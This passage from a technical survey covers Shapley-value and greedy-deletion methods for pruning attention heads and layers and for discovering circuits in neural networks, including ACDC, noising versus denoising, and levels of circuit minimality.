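Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made this sampling fast enough for large networks. Their players were the filters of image-recognition networks, including the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, and they ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average. They truncated each order by counting every later marginal effect as zero once the removals had pushed performance below a threshold. They also treated the estimation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines to try next. To identify the 100 most valuable filters, they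 computed a confidence interval for each filter's value and continued sampling only the filters whose interval included the current 100th-highest value.

In a smaller network, the bandit rule reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters, and its ranking correlated at 0.988 with the ranking from the slower method. Truncation gave roughly another tenfold saving. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. The estimator is still used, for example in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which applies it to networks that learn a series of tasks.

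### Held and Yang's truncated estimate

*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022; conference version 2023) is the founding study of this method for attention heads. Held and Yang wanted to know why models trained on many languages get worse at each one as the number of languages grows. They hypothesised that some heads specialise in patterns of particular languages and add noise when the model reads others. To test this, they needed a score that separates harmful heads from helpful ones. Shapley values can do this because they can be negative, whereas the gradient score of Michel and colleagues takes absolute values.

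They fine-tuned XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English data only. One task, XNLI, is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 languages. The other is to label parts of speech, which they tested in 13 of these languages. For each task and language, the payoff was accuracy on 512 development examples. They never updated the weights after removing heads.

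Held and Yang used both of Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts, but with different rules. They stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained, regardless of accuracy, to bias the estimates towards a head's effect when most of the network is present.

A full Shapley value averages over sets in which half of the other heads are missing on average. Truncation lowers this average to a quarter, so any other given head has already been removed in only about a quarter of the samples for head i. Relative to the effect of removing head i alone, an interaction between two heads therefore gets a weight of about 1/4 instead of 1/2, and an interaction among three heads gets about 1/12 instead of 1/3. The truncated value describes head i's effect in a mostly intact model, and it is closer to a single ablation than a Shapley value should be.

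Truncation can also change the ranking. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable and removing both lowers the score by 6 points, while head C contributes 2 points regardless of which other heads are missing. The full Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, so C would be removed first. In a large model with truncation, the values become about 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so C would be removed last.

The bandit rule relied on the empirical Bernstein bound, which limits how far an average of t samples is likely to be from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

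|estimate − true value| ≤ σ √(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

where σ is the standard deviation of the samples and R is the range they can take. Held and Yang set δ to 0.1 and R to 1. They stopped sampling a head once the lower end of its interval was above zero, because the head was then very unlikely to be harmful. Finally, they removed every head whose upper end was below zero. The data, not the experimenter, therefore determined how many heads to remove. Three separate runs identified the same heads.

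The second term of the bound means that small effects take many samples to establish. With these settings it equals about 10.2/t, so a head worth one percentage point of accuracy needs more than 1,000 samples even if every sample is the same. The rule also takes few samples of clearly helpful heads, which suits a search for harmful heads but leaves the order of the helpful ones less certain.

### What the removals did to accuracy

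The table shows accuracy before and after removing the heads with reliably negative values.

| Language | XNLI accuracy | Heads removed | Part-of-speech accuracy | Heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 84.1 → 85.1 | 4 | 95.7 | 0 |
| Arabic | 70.6 → 72.0 | 6 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 4 |
| Bulgarian | 76.7 → 77.8 | 6 | 90.9 | 0 |
| German | 76.8 → 78.3 | 5 | 88.8 | 0 |
| Greek | 75.4 → 76.3 | 4 | 71.5 → 72.8 | 4 |
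| Spanish | 79.8 → 80.6 | 5 | 89.8 | 0 |
| French | 77.7 → 79.7 | 5 | 81.3 → 82.6 | 2 |
| Hindi | 70.0 → 71.5 | 7 | 73.9 → 75.6 | 2 |
| Russian | 74.7 → 76.5 | 5 | 88.2 | 0 |
| Swahili | 63.4 → 63.8 | 5 | not tested | |
| Thai | 70.6 → 73.3 | 7 | not tested | |
| Turkish | 71.9 → 73.2 | 5 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Urdu | 65.9 → 67.6 | 6 | 67.3 → 69.5 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 73.3 → 75.3 | 6 | 66.3 | 0 |
| Chinese | 73.5 → 77.2 | 9 | 50.2 → 62.6 | 18 |

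XNLI accuracy rose in every language, by 1.59 points on average, and 12 of the 15 gains were statistically significant. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. Removing the heads with the lowest gradient scores raised it by only about 0.4 points on average, but this method matched the Shapley method in Hindi and in Chinese, the language with the largest XNLI gain.

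In part-of-speech labelling, seven languages had no reliably harmful heads. Removing such heads for the other six raised scores by 3.4 points on average, or 1.6 without Chinese, which gained 12.4. Removing 18 random heads also raised the Chinese score by 5.1 points, so only part of its gain reflects the choice of heads.

The fifth head in layer six had a positive Shapley value on XNLI for Swahili and a strongly negative one for all 14 other languages. When Held and Yang used the English values to choose which heads to remove for every language, most languages gained about as much on XNLI as they had with their own values, probably because this head was usually among those removed.

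These accuracies come from removing the chosen heads together, so they confirm that the heads are harmful jointly as well as on average. The results cover only small sets, though, and provide no test of redundancy. Interchangeable heads have positive Shapley values, so a rule that removes only heads with negative values keeps them all.

### Removing heads further down the ranking

In a second experiment, Held and Yang removed heads cumulatively, starting with those of lowest Shapley value, and tracked XNLI accuracy. They call this iterative pruning, following Michel and colleagues, but they calculated the ranking only once, in the intact model. The method is therefore fixed-ranking removal with a better-informed ranking.

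Accuracy stayed above the intact model's for the first six removals. Averaged over all pruning levels, the truncated bandit estimate kept accuracy 5.8 points higher than random removal, 1.6 higher than Shapley values from plain Monte Carlo sampling and 0.6 higher than the gradient score. Its lead was largest with 44% of the heads left, at 12.2 points over the gradient score, 15.1 over plain sampling and 20.9 over random removal. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, the gradient score was ahead, but neither pruned model did much better than chance.

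The Shapley ranking leads by 0.6 on average and 12.2 at its peak, so the two rankings must have been close, or the gradient score ahead, over much of the range. Its advantage is concentrated where about half the model has been removed. A fixed ranking by single-head scores should be unreliable there, because many backup heads and the heads they support will be gone.

The lead over plain Monte Carlo sampling is harder to interpret because truncation changes both the estimate's noise and the quantity it estimates. The lead may come from lower noise, or a head's effect in a mostly intact model may be a better guide to pruning than the full Shapley average.

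The calculation took several days on a single graphics processor and used about 3.27 × 10^16 floating-point operations, roughly 98 times as many as the gradient score.

### Shapley values for whole layers

Later studies mostly moved from heads to layers, which are fewer. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated each attention block and each MLP block as a player. They removed at most four blocks at once, always consecutive ones, arguing that distant blocks interact less. The three most valuable blocks accounted for 29% of the total value in Llama-3-8B and 37% in Llama-3-70B, and almost all of them were at the start of the network. Removing one of them could lower the model's performance to chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that truncating the calculation this way inflates the values but keeps them in the right order. The example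 with heads A, B and C shows that this does not hold in general.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, sampled much larger removals. They started from a pair of layers that greedy removal does not find. Removing layer 27 alone gave a perplexity of 14.985, the lowest for any single layer, followed by layer 10 at 14.992 and layer 11 at 15.015. Using a fixed ranking or re-measuring after the first removal leads to removing layers 27 and 10, which gave a perplexity of 15.454. Removing layers 10 and 11 gave 15.428. The difference is tiny, but in this measured case the best pair to remove excludes the best single layer to remove.

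To estimate Shapley values, Ding and colleagues first measured the perplexity of 8,000 randomly pruned versions of the model. For a 32-layer model, equal numbers of these versions kept 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers. They then fitted a regression to these random ablations, training a very small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict the ratio of the intact model's perplexity to the pruned model's from the list of surviving layers. They used this surrogate to estimate the marginal effects for 80,000 further combinations and removed the layers with the lowest average effects.

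The whole procedure took about half an hour for Llama-2-7B on one GPU. At the speed of the first stage, measuring the same marginal effects directly would take about 160 hours, although the paper gives 320. The surrogate explained about 94% of the variation among new combinations of the sizes it had trained on. This fell to 25% when three of the five test sizes were smaller (16, 14 and 12 layers).

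They compare a fixed Shapley ranking with SLEB, the greedy procedure of Song and colleagues, which re-measures after each removal. Both methods chose layers using the same ten short passages from books. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, where lower is better.

| Model | Method | 3 layers removed | 6 layers | 9 layers | 12 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Greedy | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
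| | Shapley | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Greedy | 19.8 | 26.6 | 38.1 | 65.9 |
| | Shapley | 20.7 | 24.6 | 37.5 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Greedy | 20.4 | 33.6 | 63.8 | 126.9 |
| | Shapley | 18.6 | 25.4 | 45.3 | 304.5 |

The Shapley ranking did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, including all six with six or nine layers removed. It used far more evaluations than greedy removal, which needs only 318 to remove 12 layers. The results for 12 layers deserve little weight, because when Ding and colleagues varied the number of sampled combinations and the text used for scoring, the Llama-2-7B result ranged from 38.1 to 61.9, which is worse than the greedy figure. With nine layers removed, it stayed between 24.6 and 25.8.

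They also tested how the choice of sampled combinations affects the ranking. After nine removals from Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 24.6 when they fixed the sizes of the combinations and 60.0 when they drew them completely at random. Completely random combinations presumably leave only about half the layers, and a model missing that many layers performs so badly that removing another changes little. This supports Held and Yang's decision to sample mostly intact models. The most successful "Shapley" rankings therefore come from estimates that depart from Shapley's formula by counting only the removal sizes that matter for pruning.

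Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, went further in this direction by considering, for each layer, only a window of three, five or seven neighbouring layers and keeping all the others intact. A window of five needs at most 512 evaluations for a 32-layer model. They used the Shapley values to decide what fraction of the individual weights to delete from each layer, deleting less from more valuable layers, and removed no layer entirely. When they deleted 70% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, varying the fraction by layer lowered perplexity from 70.8 to 35.0 with one pruning method and from 18.4 to 15.1 with another. At 50%, the gains were under 1% with both methods.

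In a direct comparison, the window estimates gave slightly better results than an existing method for approximating the full Shapley value. Uneven pruning limits the harm from misleading values. If two layers can replace each other and both get low values, each loses somewhat more of its weights, but neither is removed entirely.

### Combinations of heads, and a payoff without ablation

In *Cooperative or Competitive?*, Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the interactions separate instead of averaging them into one value per head. For each set T of heads within a layer, they calculated the Harsanyi dividend, which has the same formula as I(T) but uses payoff in place of removal cost. It starts from a layer with all its heads masked, whereas I(T) starts from the intact model. For a pair of heads, the dividend also tends to have the opposite sign to I(T). If either of two heads is enough to earn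 one point, each earns 1 alone and the two together still earn 1, so the dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive dividend indicates complementarity. Qu and colleagues interpret negative dividends as competition between heads, but redundancy would also produce them.

Qu and colleagues treated heads that share the same keys and values as one player, which left eight players and 256 combinations per layer. The payoff was the log-odds of the right answer. To mask a head, they made it attend almost equally to every token available to it, so it still passed on an average of the information from those tokens. Most dividends were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some were negative. If the same holds more widely, a small number of interactions may explain most joint effects. But the study covers only combinations within a layer, so it cannot detect a backup in a later layer than the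 head it replaces. They used the dividends to choose which heads' attention to even out, rather than which heads to prune. Evening out the attention of those heads raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 66.5% to 77.0%.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, prunes heads by a Shapley score, but the score does not measure importance under joint ablation because its payoff involves no ablation. For each head, he recorded which token received the most attention in each of 500 mathematics problems. The payoff of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, which measures how unpredictable they are. A head whose attention moves around unpredictably therefore gets a high score even if no later component uses its output, while one that always attends to the same position gets a low score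 even if the information it moves from there is essential.

The score also handles redundancy the wrong way round. Bouchaffra keeps only single heads and pairs, which gives

φ_i = H_i + ½ Σ M_ij, summed over the other heads j in the layer

where H_i is the entropy of head i's record and M_ij is the mutual information between two records, or how much one reveals about the other. By his own general formula for dividends, the pair term should be H_ij − H_i − H_j, where H_ij is the pair's joint entropy. This equals −M_ij. With the plus sign, a head that duplicates others gains credit for doing so, and pruning is more likely to keep it.

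The pruning test itself removes heads jointly. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on the mathematics problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random heads. For removals of 12% or less, random choices were sometimes better. The score evidently carries some information about which heads can be removed with less damage, but random removal is a weak baseline.

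### What averaging loses

Even exact Shapley values poorly predict the effect of removing some sets of heads together. As in Game 1, two interchangeable heads split the credit for performance that either can maintain alone, so pruning by a fixed ranking may remove both.

The name-movers and backups of GPT-2 small show how this could happen. In Gong and colleagues' work, the damage was 0.28 from removing the name-movers, 0.30 from removing the backups and 1.30 from removing both. If we treat each group as one player, their Shapley values are therefore 0.64 and 0.66. Now suppose a third group contributes 0.70 independently, and we have to remove two of the three groups. If we choose by Shapley value, we remove the name-movers and backups, and the damage is 1.30. Removing the third group and the name-movers would do only 0.98 of damage.

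Researchers who use Shapley values to choose data have found the same problem. *Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory* (2022), which ranks sets of genes, notes that redundant players are ranked next to each other. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three variables in a chain, where X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise and the target is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing. Yet if the payoff is the variance explained, their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, against 11/6 for X₃, because each can add to the variance explained when it comes before X₃. A positive Shapley value therefore does not prove that a component is needed.

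*A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (2021) proves that, with four or more players, the k players with the highest Shapley values can form the worst possible set of size k, even when the payoff is submodular (has diminishing returns). The theorem concerns specially built payoffs, so it rules out a general guarantee for ranking by Shapley value but doesn't predict how often the ranking fails in real models.

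*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a milder form of the failure. Training examples with high Shapley values tended to help with the same test cases, so a selected set had more credit than it needed on some cases and too little on others. The paper proposes keeping a separate Shapley value for each test case and choosing a set that covers more of the cases. This adds almost no computation, because every sampled run already produces a result for each case. Keeping a separate value of each attention head for each prompt would add almost no computation for the same reason.

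But averaging has an advantage over greedy removal, because the Shapley value includes a share of a head's interactions with heads that are still present. In the earlier example where X is a backup for both Y and Z, greedy removal missed the best pair because it removed X first. The Shapley values are 3.0 for X and 1.6 for each of the others, so removing the two lowest-ranked heads correctly removes Y and Z, even with a fixed ranking.

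Averaging also discards information in the sampled orders. If heads A and B are interchangeable, removing A has no effect while B is present and a large effect once B is gone. An experimenter could detect this redundancy without running the model again by comparing A's effects in the two cases at similar stages of removal. A 144-head model has 10,296 pairs of heads, so each comparison would need many samples to distinguish a real difference from noise.

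### Recomputing the values after each removal

One fix is to remove the head with the lowest value, estimate the Shapley values of the remaining heads in the reduced model, and repeat. This combines greedy removal's updating with an average that accounts for later removals. In the three-group example, removing the name-movers first would raise the backups' value from 0.66 to 1.02, and the third group would be removed next. In Games 1 and 2, recomputing the values leads to the optimal pair. The method still produces a single order of nested sets, so it cannot be optimal at every size.

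The obstacle is the amount of computation. If Held and Yang had removed 72 heads this way, the 72 rounds would have taken about 54 times as much computation as their original calculation. This estimate accounts for having fewer heads in each round and assumes that each head needs as many samples as before. The original calculation took several days on one GPU, so the full run would take months, although many processors could share the work.

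Recomputing after every 14 or 15 heads would reduce the factor to about four. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) makes a similar compromise in ordinary greedy removal, removing several groups of heads between measurements because re-measuring after each group takes too much computation. But a batch may include two interchangeable heads, and both would then be removed before the next update. The gene-ranking method penalises any candidate that overlaps with those already chosen. Pruning could similarly hold back a head whose likely substitute is already in the batch.

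Ancona and colleagues describe a partial form of recomputation. They prune one layer at a time, starting near the output, so the Shapley values for each layer come from a network whose later layers are already smaller. But they also retrain between layers, which mixes the effect of updating the values with the effect of changing the weights.

Once a surrogate has learned to predict the performance of any set of surviving layers, it can give new Shapley values for a partly pruned model without running the language model again, as long as the sets stay within the sizes it was trained on. Ding and colleagues instead used a single ranking to remove layers. Their closest test of recalculating was an experiment on 4-bit quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. Removing six layers from Llama-2-7B and then quantising it gave a perplexity of 19.8 on WikiText2. Removing three layers,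 quantising, recalculating the values and removing three more gave 19.5. But quantising first and then removing six layers using one ranking gave 18.6, so the small gain from recalculating may be due to the quantisation.

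## Greedy deletion in the search for circuits

Most of the pruning methods discussed so far remove a chosen number of components and try to limit the damage. In a search for a circuit, the researcher instead chooses how much change in the model's output to tolerate, and the procedure deletes components, or connections between them, as long as the change stays within that limit. The remaining components and connections form the proposed circuit.

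### Deleting connections one at a time

The best-known procedure of this kind is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in 2023. ACDC deletes connections between components. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each component w connects directly to every later component v. To delete one connection, ACDC gives v the output that w produces on a corrupted sentence, such as one with different names, while all other components still receive w's normal output.

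```
H ← the full network
for each component v, from the output back to the input:
    for each earlier component w that feeds v:
        H′ ← H without the connection from w to v
        if D(H′) − D(H) < τ:
            H ← H′
```

D(H) is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and H's. It is zero when the two give every token the same probability. D(H) therefore measures the combined effect of deleting all the connections removed so far, and D(H′) − D(H) is the marginal effect of deleting the next one.

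ACDC is greedy in the sense that it never restores a connection it has deleted. It tests the connections in a fixed order and deletes each one whose marginal effect is below the threshold τ, whereas greedy removal as described earlier looks for the connection with the smallest marginal effect before every deletion. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so an ACDC run needs about 32,000 tests, while searching before every deletion would take about 512 million.

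The order of testing matters most when two heads can replace each other, because the search deletes whichever it tests first. ACDC must work backwards from the output, but the order in which it tests the earlier components that feed a given component is a free setting. The researchers tested later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones within a layer. When two interchangeable heads feed the same component, this order keeps the one in the earlier layer, or the lower-numbered one if they share a layer, regardless of how much the model uses each. The researchers report one case in which changing the order changed the result.

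The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it doesn't limit the total increase. If removing each of ten connections adds 0.05 to the divergence and τ is 0.06, ACDC removes all ten, and the divergence rises by 0.5. A lower threshold keeps more connections, so researchers usually run ACDC at several thresholds and compare the circuits.

The researchers tested whether ACDC could recover circuits that people had already found by hand. One was for the task described earlier, completing a sentence about a war with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections in GPT-2 small for this task. The earlier work had also found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On this task and on IOI, ACDC matched the manual circuits better than a fixed ranking based on the gradient score of Michel and colleagues did.

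ACDC was less reliable on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. It did poorly when the researchers replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when they used zeros instead. Manually found circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, because people found them through similar patching experiments and may have missed the same redundant components.

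### Testing a circuit by removing parts of it

Wang and colleagues designed a test for heads missing from a circuit. Their 26-head IOI circuit is fairly faithful, meaning that its output is close to the full model's. With all other heads ablated, its margin is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. But a circuit containing only one of two interchangeable heads would be just as faithful as one containing both.

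They therefore compare the circuit C with the model M after removing the same heads from each. If F is the average margin and K is any subset of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. A complete circuit has a low score for every K. If C includes head A but not its substitute B, then removing A disables the circuit but not the model, and the score for K = {A} is high.

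A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues considered testing them all intractable, but one graphics processor could do it in about a month at 0.02 seconds per ablation, the speed Gong and colleagues reached on 48 prompts. For the set K of heads to remove, Wang and colleagues instead used ten random subsets, whole classes of heads such as the name-movers, and high-scoring subsets found by greedy search.

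The random subsets and the classes all gave low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The same two methods did reveal gaps in a simpler circuit that left out, among others, the backup name-movers and the two heads that lower the margin. This simpler circuit was more faithful, with a margin only 0.1 from the model's, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have selected the less complete circuit. However, random subsets are a fairly weak test because they remove half the circuit on average, which may damage both the circuit and the model too much for a difference to show.

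At each step of the greedy search, Wang and colleagues drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added the best one to K. They ran the search ten times and kept the highest-scoring sets, including sets from partway through a run. The search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. By this test, the full circuit was about as incomplete as the simpler one. Their text describes choosing the head that most increases the incompleteness score, but their printed algorithm chooses the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own margin. If the experiments followed the printed version, a search that chose heads by their incompleteness score might find even higher scores.

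They list four of the sets:

| Heads in K | Roles in the circuit |
| --- | --- |
| 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5, 2.2 | Two name-movers, two induction heads, one previous-token head |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | One name-mover, two heads that lower the margin, one that steers the name-movers, one induction head, one previous-token head |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | One head that lowers the margin, one induction head, two previous-token heads |
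| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | One name-mover, two heads that lower the margin, one backup, one duplicate-token head, one induction head, one previous-token head |

Wang and colleagues found such mixtures hard to interpret and left them for future work. A high score shows that the circuit and the model differ, but not which missing heads cause the difference. All four sets contain at least one induction head and one previous-token head, and the circuit uses both types to detect the repeated name. Heads outside the circuit may also be able to detect it. That would fit the result in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, where 24 other heads could largely make up for the loss of head 4.11. However, that experiment used a different task.

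### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues attribute much of this incompleteness to how connections combine. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. In terms of the effects of removing inputs, these gates correspond to complementarity, redundancy and simple addition, respectively.

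The gates a search recovers depend on the direction of the test. Most methods, including ACDC, run the model on the clean sentence and swap in activations from the corrupted one, which Chen and colleagues call noising. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and swaps in clean activations.

Suppose an OR gate has inputs A and B. Under noising, a greedy search first corrupts A. The output doesn't change, because B is intact, so the search deletes A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting B now turns the gate off, so the search keeps B. Under denoising, both inputs start out corrupted, and restoring either one turns the gate on, so the search keeps both. With an AND gate, corrupting either input turns the gate off, so noising finds both. Under denoising, restoring A has no effect while B is corrupted, so the search excludes A and leaves it restored. Restoring B then turns the gate on,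 so the search keeps only B.

| Search | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, noising | All | One | All |
| Greedy, denoising | One | All | All |
| Gradient estimate, noising | All | None | All |
| Gradient estimate, denoising | None | All | All |
| Greedy, both combined | All | All | All |

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions for the separate directions on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With both heads working, x is 2. The OR gate's gradient is zero at that point, so a gradient estimate misses both heads. ACDC kept one head, and the search order determined which.

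To combine the directions in ACDC, they measure each connection's effect under both noising and denoising, and delete the connection only if the two effects add up to less than τ. An input to an OR gate then survives because of its effect under denoising, even though it has none under noising. Running the two searches separately also reveals the type of gate. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, those only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and those in both belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, its extra ADDER connections look like AND connections.

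They tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the table. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC, which is also expected, since one input is enough to keep an OR gate working.

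The circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For 1,000-connection ACDC circuits on the IOI task, pairs disagreed on an average of 21.8 more connections with noising alone than with both directions. This difference is only about 2% of the circuit's size, so OR gates seem to account for a small amount of random variation between whole circuits, even though they can determine whether particular heads are kept.

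In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one of the heads that steer the name-movers, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. The three name-movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, which is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that these heads are redundant with their backups but not with one another.

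These results have two limitations. First, Chen and colleagues measured completeness by removing the whole circuit at once, which is an easier test than Wang and colleagues' comparison over many subsets K. Second, the three gates cannot describe every interaction. For example, head 10.7 lowers the margin in the intact model but raises it once the name-movers are removed, which no input to an AND, OR or ADDER gate would do.

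### Four levels of minimality

Greedy deletion can also leave too much in the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four levels of minimality, including the local and cardinal levels introduced earlier, and proves which of them greedy deletion reaches. The paper's test differs slightly from ACDC's. After each deletion, the circuit must remain faithful, meaning that its total difference from the model stays within a tolerance, so small losses cannot add up beyond that limit.

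A toy network from the paper illustrates the levels. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six units:

- u₁ = x₂
- u₂ = u₃ = x₁
- u₄ = u₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- u₆ = 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six units. This always equals x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

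| Level | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | u₁, u₂, u₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | u₂, u₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | The network contains no smaller faithful circuit | u₁ |

Whatever order it follows, greedy deletion removes only u₆ from this network. It stops with five units because deleting any one of them changes the output, although u₁ alone would be enough. The paper extends the example to networks with m pairs of units that cancel each other. Greedy deletion keeps all 2m + 1 hidden units in these networks although one is enough, so there is no limit to how oversized its circuits can be.

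A single pass, like ACDC's, does not even guarantee local minimality. Suppose a late head only cancels the harmful output of an earlier head. The search works back from the output, so it tests the late head first and keeps it, because removing it would let the harm through. It then deletes the earlier head. The late head now has nothing to cancel, but the search has already passed it. The paper's remedy is to repeat the pass over the surviving components until a full pass deletes nothing, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit. For 144 heads, one pass takes 144 tests, and repeated passes take at most 10,440, the same number as greedy removal of every head.

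Stronger guarantees need monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass in any order then yields a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let i be a component of C that is not in C′. When the search tested i, the other remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were faithful. The search would therefore have deleted i, which contradicts i being in C.

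The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small violate this condition. Wang and colleagues' full circuit contains every head in their simpler circuit, yet the full circuit's margin differs from the model's by 0.46 and the simpler circuit's differs by 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, adding the remaining heads to the simpler circuit would make a faithful circuit unfaithful.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how to obtain monotonicity by making the test much stricter. The circuit must stay within tolerance for every input in a continuous region, and for every set of values that the missing components could take on inputs in that region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit then only narrows the range of cases, so the worst case cannot get worse. The proof also assumes that any combination of activations taken from different inputs could occur on a single input, which is a strong assumption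 because the activations of a network's components usually depend on one another.

The experiments used four small image-processing networks with 8 to 72 components. Greedy deletion that checked faithfulness only on sample images took less than a second on average, but the circuits stayed within tolerance under all very small changes to those images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. Checking every deletion with a formal verifier raised this to 100%, but the circuits were 2% to 26% larger and each search took 3 to 50 minutes on average. Such verifiers cannot yet handle large language models.

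### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Even with monotonicity, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour survives if head A is present, or if heads B and C are both present. Then {A} and {B, C} are each subset-minimal. A search that tests A first deletes it and ends with B and C, while one that tests B or C first ends with A alone.

Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general. In a network whose output is an AND of several OR gates, where one component may feed several gates, the output survives only if every OR gate keeps at least one input. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that includes an input to every gate. Finding this set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in practical time. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied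 such questions systematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites their paper for the intractability of explanations with formal guarantees.

Adolfi and colleagues also introduced an easily reached goal called quasi-minimality. Their procedure lists the components in some order and uses binary search to find a point where deleting everything before it leaves a faithful circuit, but deleting the next component too does not. For the 32,000 connections of GPT-2 small, this would take 15 tests instead of ACDC's 32,000, but it would show only that one of the remaining components is necessary given the others.

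The link to hitting sets also provides a way to check greedy circuits. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks it, then under monotonicity every faithful circuit must include at least one member of that group. No faithful circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every such group found so far. If that set is itself faithful, it is as small as a faithful circuit can be.

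The researchers computed this limit for a 31-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, using groups of up to three neurons and one image at a time. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as small as the limit, so greedy deletion can find the smallest possible circuit, at least in a tiny network with a test designed to be monotonic. The binary search was faster but left larger circuits, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

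### Trying several deletion orders

A simple way to partly remedy order dependence is to repeat the deletion in different orders and keep the smallest circuit. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, used eight random orders on an 18-component transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of people's movements. They wanted to find the components that make its predictions follow the Doppler law, which relates radar frequency to speed.

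Their search builds a circuit before pruning it. It repeatedly adds whichever component most improves the circuit's agreement with the law, until the circuit recovers a target share of the full model's agreement. It then deletes any components that have become unnecessary, in each of the eight orders. The researchers raised the target in steps from 30% to 90%, and the search could delete only components added since the previous step. The final circuit had nine of the 18 components and recovered 91% of the model's agreement score. The researchers do not report how much the results differed between the eight orders. The circuit may not be the smallest possible, though an exhaustive search of all 262,144 subsets was probably feasible.

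Trying eight random orders helps a lot when there is only one unlucky choice to avoid. In the example with A, B and C, a random order has a one in three chance of testing A first and ending with the larger circuit. All eight orders would do so only once in 6,561 attempts. But if a network contained ten independent groups like this, a single order would make the best choice in all ten less than 2% of the time, and at least one of eight orders would do so about 13% of the time. In the XOR network, no number of orders would help.

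Keeping only the smallest circuit also discards evidence of redundancy. If a search starts from the full network and two heads are interchangeable, each random deletion order is equally likely to keep either one. The probability that eight orders all keep the same head is 1 in 128, so comparing the eight circuits would almost always reveal the redundancy.

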